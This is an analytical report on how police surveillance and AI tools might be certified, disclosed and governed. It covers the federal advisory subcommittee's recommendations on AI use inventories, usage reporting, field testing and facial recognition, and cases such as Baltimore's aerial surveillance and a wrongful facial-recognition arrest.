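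Many interviewees distrusted pass marks. They doubted that anyone could set an agreed standard for racial justice, and some feared that judges would scrutinize evidence from a certified product less closely. They mostly wanted reliable facts, but many councils lack the expertise to interpret them. Grades for narrow matters such as accuracy and data deletion, with plain descriptions of the rest, would probably suit councils best.

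It is hard to measure whether a product works. A certifier could check its technical specification, its effect on police work or its effect on public safety. For street cameras, that might mean picture sharpness, the number of cases solved, or whether residents are safer. Technical tests are the easiest, but they are still expensive because vendors keep changing their software. The broader measures need data that many departments do not collect, and the cameras may not be the cause of a fall in crime.

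*Police Tech*, a 2023 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours wider police use of technology, cites ShotSpotter's claim that its gunshot detection system is 97 per cent accurate. It also reports that the system alerted police in Oakland to more than 6,000 gunshots in 2020, and that nobody had called the police about 91 per cent of them. If those figures are right, the microphones detect many shots that police would otherwise miss. The figures do not establish that officers solved more shootings or that fewer people fired guns.

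Friedman and colleagues offer a cheaper option: regulating what vendors may claim. A certifier could require that independent researchers check each claim, or that the vendor publish the data behind it. Evidence from 2026 strengthens the case. In February, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published *Selling Safety*, a guide for journalists, with the Center for Just Journalism and IPVM, which researches the surveillance industry. EFF's announcement described a business that relies on "manufacturing the appearance of effectiveness, not measuring it".

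The guide links to a Flock Safety blog post claiming that the company's technology solves 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States, and to the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 action against Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, for deceiving users about its product. *Selling Surveillance*, by S.T.O.P., another group critical of surveillance, also accuses the industry of deceptive advertising, but reviewers from EFF and IPVM worked on it, so it isn't fully separate evidence. EFF campaigns against much of this technology, and a list of bad cases doesn't show how common they are. Still, a federal regulator brought the Evolv case, and a claim as large as Flock's deserves an independent check before a council relies on it.

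### Certifying cameras for the street but not the sky

A certifier must also decide how to address the ways police use a technology, since equipment that works well can still be used for a bad purpose. It could test only the equipment, but Baltimore's street cameras might have passed every such test and still have shown analysts the faces of people they were tracking from the air.

Certification could influence how police use a technology through its design. The vendor might have to build in a public log of every outside system that draws on the footage, which could have exposed the link to the planes in 2016. Design has limits, though, because software cannot easily distinguish a murder inquiry from a graffiti case. It can only prompt officers for a reason and record what they type.

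The certifier could instead approve particular uses. In the authors' example, it might certify CitiWatch as an ordinary street-camera network but not as part of an aerial surveillance system. If police then connected the cameras to planes, the certificate would not cover that use, and they could no longer present the flights as merely extending something the public had accepted.

Certification only works if somebody checks compliance, and weak enforcement is one of the main objections to it. A voluntary body cannot fine a police department. Friedman and colleagues suggest tip lines, regular audits of search records, withdrawal of the certificate, and purchase contracts that let a city recover its money. Baltimore's police had signed a contract that limited tracking, but they exceeded those limits within six months, while several teams of outside researchers were studying the programme. A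 certificate for the cameras would have bound the police less than the contract did. The auditors discovered the breach because police and the company gave them documents and answered their questions. A certifier would need to make that access a condition of the certificate.

### Who would run it, and would anyone take part?

Industry could easily dominate the process of writing standards. One international body that certifies sustainable fuels and materials draws 90 per cent of its members from producers, processors and others in the supply chain. Fairtrade, by contrast, gives producers and its national organisations equal representation. A balanced board for police technology would need seats for people from heavily policed neighbourhoods as well as for vendors and police.

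Even a balanced board would lack democratic legitimacy, since no one elects a certifier. Friedman and colleagues reply that a certifier can publish its reasons, invite public comment on its standards and hear complaints. That would make it more open than many police departments. But residents would still have no vote, so the certifier should inform a council's decision, not replace it. Friedman and colleagues agree that communities must make the hard choices themselves.

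Most of the people the authors consulted wanted a public certifier because they did not trust one that industry paid for. A federal body could also attract vendors quickly if Congress tied police grants to certified products. But the authors turn to certification partly because legislators avoid regulating the police, and legislators would have to create and fund a public certifier. The authors answer that politicians may be glad to pass a controversial subject to an agency and take the credit. Even if so, a later government could undo the work. The Trump administration tried in 2017 to end Energy Star, the federal label for efficient appliances, and the Biden administration sought to expand it four years later.

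A private certifier would not need Congress to act, but it might have no customers. Police have little reason to ask for a label that few products carry, which leaves vendors little reason to seek one. Some officers told the authors that the hope of avoiding public anger might not be enough to change what departments buy. That incentive has probably grown with the recent wave of cancelled license plate reader contracts. Vendors that are losing city contracts have a commercial reason to want an outsider's approval, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. The authors warn that companies may set up rival labels with weaker standards.

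Certification could also help companies fend off laws. Video game makers created age ratings when politicians threatened restrictions, and the ratings remain the main form of control in that industry. Friedman and colleagues reply that a certifier can be designed to encourage legislation. For example, it could make vendors report how often police search license plate records more than 30 days old, which would help a legislature decide how long police may keep them. It could also draft model laws and lobby for them. They add that legislators were doing little anyway, so there was little regulation to lose. That last point is weaker now that more states and cities are acting, and a certifier set up today should expect vendors to cite its label when they argue against new laws.

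Some critics think that any official label makes surveillance seem normal and that only bans will work. The authors respond that police already use these tools widely, that fewer than two dozen places had banned face recognition by early 2022, and that a certifier could refuse to consider the worst products. This response is persuasive for tools already in common use, but less so for a new one, such as an armed drone, where a certificate might help create a market that does not yet exist.

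Friedman and colleagues think certification deserves serious consideration but concede that it may not work. They are confident only that everyone needs better information from an impartial source. As of 2022, no body had ever certified police technology in this way. The closest equivalent was NIST's testing of face recognition algorithms, which ranks them by accuracy without approving any. Vendors boast of their rankings, so even a descriptive test can change what companies compete on. But NIST doesn't test how police use the algorithms, which is partly why a federal subcommittee later called for testing in the field. The need for EFF's guide in 2026 suggests that journalists still had no trusted certifier to consult. The Policing Project has continued to work on hard law and now offers a model statute that would require police to disclose and list their uses of AI and publish policies for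 them.

### Should police adopt new tools faster?

ITIF thinks slow adoption also does harm. Its report describes a drone with a thermal camera that found a stranded snowboarder in Utah and lit the way for rescuers, halving the rescue time. ITIF argues that bans would forfeit such benefits, along with tools that help expose police misconduct, such as body cameras. It thinks many critics use worst cases as a cover for prohibition.

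ITIF and Heydari both reject blanket bans and favour independent testing and more openness from police. ITIF wants the Justice Department to test tools that may be biased, states to require transparency, and police departments to run pilot studies. But ITIF would speed up deployment while officials write the rules, whereas Heydari wants the rules in place first.

ITIF's own evidence partly supports waiting. ITIF cites a 2019 review that found mixed results for software that predicts crime, and notes that police in Los Angeles and Chicago had dropped their programmes. Those cities learned through use what they might have learned earlier from testing. But some effects appear only in the field, so requiring proof before any use would keep out good tools as well as bad ones.

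A pilot is the natural compromise, but it can let police avoid the rules. Lipton, who works for EFF, writes in *Beryl Lipton's Techdirt Profile* that vendors regularly offer police free trials, often without a proper policy on use, and that in many places a trial needs no approval from outside the department. In Denver, for example, police were testing drones from two competing companies in 2026.

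Baltimore's pilot had a public vote, a written contract and outside evaluators, but police still expanded it without telling the public. The pilot may also have been too short to reveal much about crime. In the first three months, the company received no request for about half of the qualifying crimes because of technical problems and detectives' unfamiliarity with the system. A city should train its detectives before a trial begins and require another public vote before police put the tool to any new use.

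## What did the federal subcommittee recommend on police AI and facial recognition?

Heydari also worked on police technology as a member of the Law Enforcement Subcommittee of the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Congress provided for the subcommittee in a 2020 law, and it began work in August 2023, according to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report & Roadmap* (2024). The subcommittee sent its proposals to the full committee, which advises the president, and no agency had to follow them.

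Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, chaired the subcommittee. The other members included an assistant chief of the Miami police, a lawyer from the ACLU, a trade union official, several academics, and executives from Palantir, a data analytics company, and Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition software. By April 2024, Heydari led Process, one of the subcommittee's five working groups, according to NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024).

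### What the federal lists left out

Since 2020, federal agencies have had to publish a list of the ways they use AI, called an AI use case inventory. GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. The Justice Department had contributed very few of them. Its one-page 2022 list had a single entry, an FBI system for processing tips about crimes.

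In NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), the subcommittee pointed out that the FBI had by then used facial recognition for almost a decade. The Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the federal firearms bureau used it too, but the Justice Department's inventory mentioned none of this. The department added a few uses in 2023 but still left out facial recognition and licence plate readers.

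GAO had nonetheless found that the department met every inventory requirement. When asked about this, the auditors explained that the department had left the programmes out because it considered them "sensitive". The guidance allowed an exception for sensitive law enforcement uses, and nobody outside the department reviewed how it applied the exception.

Another exception covered AI in "common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation systems". Agencies often left licence plate readers off their inventories for this reason, according to FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* (2024). Bambauer told FedScoop that agencies may have thought they did not have to list a product that anyone could buy.

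The subcommittee wanted to narrow both exceptions. Agencies would start from a strong presumption of disclosure and withhold only information whose release would substantially undermine an ongoing investigation or endanger someone. They would have to record their reasons and get approval from their chief AI officer, which is a fairly weak check because that officer works for the same agency. The subcommittee also called for "oversight" of these decisions but did not say who would provide it.

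Heydari told FedScoop that it was "kind of hard to believe" that merely mentioning a tool would be sensitive when most people would guess at it anyway. He said that if a use might affect people's rights or safety, "then we don't care if it's a common commercial product". He also thought secrecy was bad for the police: "If you're not transparent, you're going to engender mistrust".

This is convincing for facial recognition, which police are widely known to use. It is less convincing for a new technique that suspects could avoid once they knew about it, a risk the subcommittee had acknowledged in its roadmap. But such cases are probably rare, and an agency could still ask its chief AI officer for an exception.

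### Use policies, yearly counts and field tests

Because a list entry reveals little about how officers use a tool, the subcommittee proposed further duties for "high-risk" AI, meaning AI that affects people's rights or safety. The White House budget office (OMB) had already set minimum safeguards for such tools in a March 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo required agencies to presume that facial recognition, gunshot detection and tracking vehicles with plate readers affect rights, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

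In NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024), the subcommittee recommended that agencies write a policy for each high-risk tool and publish it if the tool belongs on the agency's public list. The policy would specify which offences officers may use the tool to investigate, who may use it, what training they need, and whether a supervisor or court must approve. It would also cover how long the agency keeps data and who it shares the data with. The recommendation does not require agencies to invite public comment on a policy or to finish it before they start using the tool, so it falls short of front-end accountability, although it would give outsiders a text to criticise.

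Heydari's Process group proposed the yearly usage report. NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) would have each agency publish how often it used a tool, for what purposes, and which staff roles used it. It would also have the agency report the total cost, including grants and private donations, and any use on behalf of other agencies. These last two items would expose two of the workarounds that worry Heydari and others: gifts that bypass the budget and searches that one police force runs for another.

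The subcommittee approved the proposal on 5 April 2024 by six votes to none, with three members absent, including the ACLU's Esha Bhandari. Those in favour included the Miami assistant chief and both company executives, whose organisations might have to do the counting. Anthony Bak of Palantir said that agencies' computer systems should produce the figures easily, according to FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?*. Benji Hutchinson of Rank One thought it would be harder to get different agencies to follow a standard approach.

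A visit to Miami had helped persuade members that usage counts matter. They asked the city's police how many times a year they used facial recognition, and were told "around 40". Bambauer said the figure changed her impression of the technology, so a count can reassure the public as well as alarm it.

Bambauer's working group wrote a checklist for testing tools in the field. Under NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), a police force would first record how it performs without the tool. It would then choose a test method, from comparing a few similar cases to running a randomised trial. It would measure errors such as false arrests, and check whether some groups suffer more of them. Federal agencies would publish the results even if they rejected the tool, and federal grants would help state and local police run their own tests. The full committee approved the findings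 unanimously in September 2024, according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*.

The checklist includes an example from Miami, where the odds of police solving a violent crime were 66 per cent higher when their real-time crime centre helped. The researchers compared those cases with similar ones and adjusted for neighbourhood and type of crime. But detectives may have taken their more promising cases to the centre, and a randomised trial would have ruled that out.

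### One system on paper

Suppose a federal agency uses facial recognition to compare crime-scene images with a database of booking photos. The table applies the subcommittee's recommendations to this case.

| Document | What the public would learn | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| List entry | The agency uses facial recognition, and in what general circumstances | Operational details that would harm an ongoing investigation or endanger somebody |
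| Use policy | Permitted offences, authorised staff, required approvals, and rules for keeping and sharing data | How officers applied the policy in a particular case |
| Yearly report | Number of searches by type of crime, source of image and role of the searcher; total cost; searches for other agencies | Names, images and case files |

The policy and the report are most useful together. If the policy allowed searches only for violent crimes and the report listed 300 searches, 80 of them for shoplifting, anyone could see that officers had broken the policy without learning whom they had searched for. Bak called this a "gut check" on whether an agency follows its own rules.

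The yearly report would not, however, have to include how many matches were wrong or how many led to an arrest. An agency could run 300 searches, all for permitted crimes, and arrest ten innocent people without those arrests appearing in the report. A field test might reveal the problem, but it covers a limited period. Adding both numbers to the yearly report would be an easy improvement, at least for errors that the agency discovers.

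### The draft rules for facial recognition

A separate working group, led by Armando Aguilar of the Miami police, handled facial recognition. Its work led to NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a July paper that the subcommittee marked as a draft. The subcommittee invited comments before a public briefing on 4 September and intended the discussion to inform later recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *Police use of facial recognition technology subject of upcoming public NIST meeting* (2024). The draft therefore shows what members thought, but it was never federal policy.

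Much of what the subcommittee recommended was uncontroversial among its members. Under the recommendations, a trained person would review every result before anyone acted on it. Vendors would have to show high accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests. Police would tell anyone they prosecuted about any facial recognition search in the case, even if the software had not identified that person.

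Members disagreed about who should approve a system. Some thought police need only inform the local government and ask for feedback, some wanted the local government's prior approval, and others wanted a state law. They also disagreed about how much a match should count as evidence. One option would give it no weight in deciding whether police had grounds for an arrest. Another would treat it like an anonymous tip, which can support an arrest only alongside other evidence. A third would allow it more weight if field tests had shown that the software worked well in similar conditions.

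Members also disagreed about which databases to use. Several objected strongly to booking photos, because searching them repeatedly casts suspicion on people police have arrested before. A slight majority preferred private databases, which cover a wider range of people.

The subcommittee also worried that rules could be too strict. In its roadmap, it warned that limits on AI might cause police to miss chances to deter crime and to rely more on interrogations, eyewitnesses and consent searches, which carry their own risks to civil liberties. According to the draft, some members hoped to encourage wide-area face scanning to find missing children and trafficking victims, while others feared that this would justify building cameras for mass surveillance. The subcommittee postponed this question and all others about large-scale tracking, so the draft has no rules for a live network like Project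 NOLA's.

The worry about under-use is a fair objection to only some of these rules. Requiring a state law could keep a useful tool from police for years, but publishing a list entry and a yearly count takes some staff time without preventing any searches.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

On 14 July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs its maker had taken from the internet. Although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. Vagle recounts the case in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* and cites similar wrongful arrests in New York and Orlando.

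Neither a list entry nor a yearly count would have helped her. A use policy might have helped if it had required officers to check where a suspect was before seeking a warrant. But the software's manufacturer already said that police must corroborate a match independently, and it is unclear how much they did so. Police later admitted "a few errors", including relying on a "partner agency" that used AI tools, and changed their policies.

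Vagle argues that such tools encourage people to trust the software over their own judgement. If so, stating that a match is only a lead is not enough. The Marshals Service makes the same promise about Clearview AI, which also collects photographs from the internet. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the agency's 2025 entry describes a match as an "investigative lead" that officers must corroborate. The promise would be credible only if a supervisor or judge had to see the other evidence before approving an arrest.

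The draft framework would have come closer to preventing Lipps's arrest. Either of its two stricter options on evidence would have barred police from relying on the match alone. The rule on disclosure to defendants might also have shortened her time in jail by giving her lawyer something to challenge. But the majority's preference for private databases would have left the risk of a false match in place. A database of North Dakota booking photos would presumably not have included Lipps, and the more faces a database holds, the more likely it is to include an innocent person who resembles the suspect.

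### What became of the recommendations

Later federal policy matched the subcommittee's advice on inventories most closely. In August 2024, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to withhold only the details they could not release, to justify withholding a whole entry, and never to withhold one merely to avoid embarrassment. FedScoop reported that OMB also dropped a proposed exemption for routine commercial products. The subcommittee may have influenced these changes, but others also asked for more disclosure. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, had pressed OMB on withholding in December 2023.

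Most of the changes remained in place under a new administration. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the March 2024 memo but kept the inventories and put the riskiest uses into a single "high-impact" category. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report everyday uses, such as sorting email, collectively, but must list every high-impact use individually, even if it involves a commercial product. Heydari had argued for much the same distinction.

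The other proposals had less success. On the 2025 form, agencies report whether they have tested a high-impact tool and trained its operators, but not the test results, the use policy, the number of uses or the yearly cost.

The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* had 241 entries for 2024, up 1,507 per cent in a year, which implies 15 the year before. The department said it had favoured releasing part of a sensitive entry over withholding all of it. The 2025 inventory had 315 entries, 114 of them high-impact, and included facial recognition at both the FBI and the Marshals Service.

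Adding entries has not always made the inventory more informative. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reported that the FBI's three clearly labelled facial recognition entries all had 2025 start dates, though the bureau had used the technology for years. None of the FBI's high-impact tools already in use had completed the required risk management steps.

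In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer said the bureau had 139 approved AI uses, compared with 50 on its public list, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI may have approved many of them after the list came out in January, and it said the next list would include them, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. But it does show that a yearly list can be badly out of date within months. The Justice Department had also missed an April deadline for bringing its high-impact uses up to standard.

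The subcommittee appears to be dormant. The full committee voted on a draft report for the incoming Trump administration in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). By July 2026 it had no meetings scheduled, though the government was still inviting nominations for both bodies, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*.

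### How federal money could reach local police

The inventories cover only federal agencies, but most American police work for cities, counties and states. At the April 2024 meeting, subcommittee members asked for a briefing on how the federal government influences local police. Heydari had just published an article on one form of that influence.

*The Invisible Driver of Policing* (Heydari, 2024) examines the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which Congress created to make car manufacturers build safer vehicles. Over time the agency became more deferential to the industry and relied on police to change how people drive. For three decades it funded and trained local police to make large numbers of traffic stops, and promoted the stops as a way to catch drug traffickers, violent criminals and even terrorists. Lawyers call a stop "pretextual" when an officer uses a traffic violation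 as a reason to look for other crimes. The agency and its partners trained tens of thousands of officers, with almost no public oversight.

It is hard to say how many stops the programmes caused, because police made such stops long before the programmes began and the agency does not collect or publish data on their effects. But Heydari's history shows that a federal agency with no power to command local police can still spread a practice among them through money and training.

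The federal government could use the same methods to spread rules. Heydari's *Rethinking Federal Inducement of Pretext Stops* (2024) catalogued the federal grants, databases, task forces and technology that encourage pretext stops, and proposed a central review of federal policing programmes. Such a review could cover whether facial recognition grants should require recipients to publish a use policy and yearly counts. Police departments that buy body cameras with certain federal grants must already certify that they have policies on use, data storage and privacy. *H.R. 4695* (2025), a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would similarly tie some federal funds to rules on facial recognition, including search logs, reports and audits.

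A grant condition binds only departments that want the money, and a police foundation may pay for the same software without conditions. The federal government can also use grants to promote surveillance, as it did with the high-tech policing programme that New Orleans turned down. Heydari's traffic research is a warning, because the highway agency changed local policing for decades while few local voters knew it was involved. To support front-end accountability, federal grant conditions should require a local public vote on the technology as well as a written policy.
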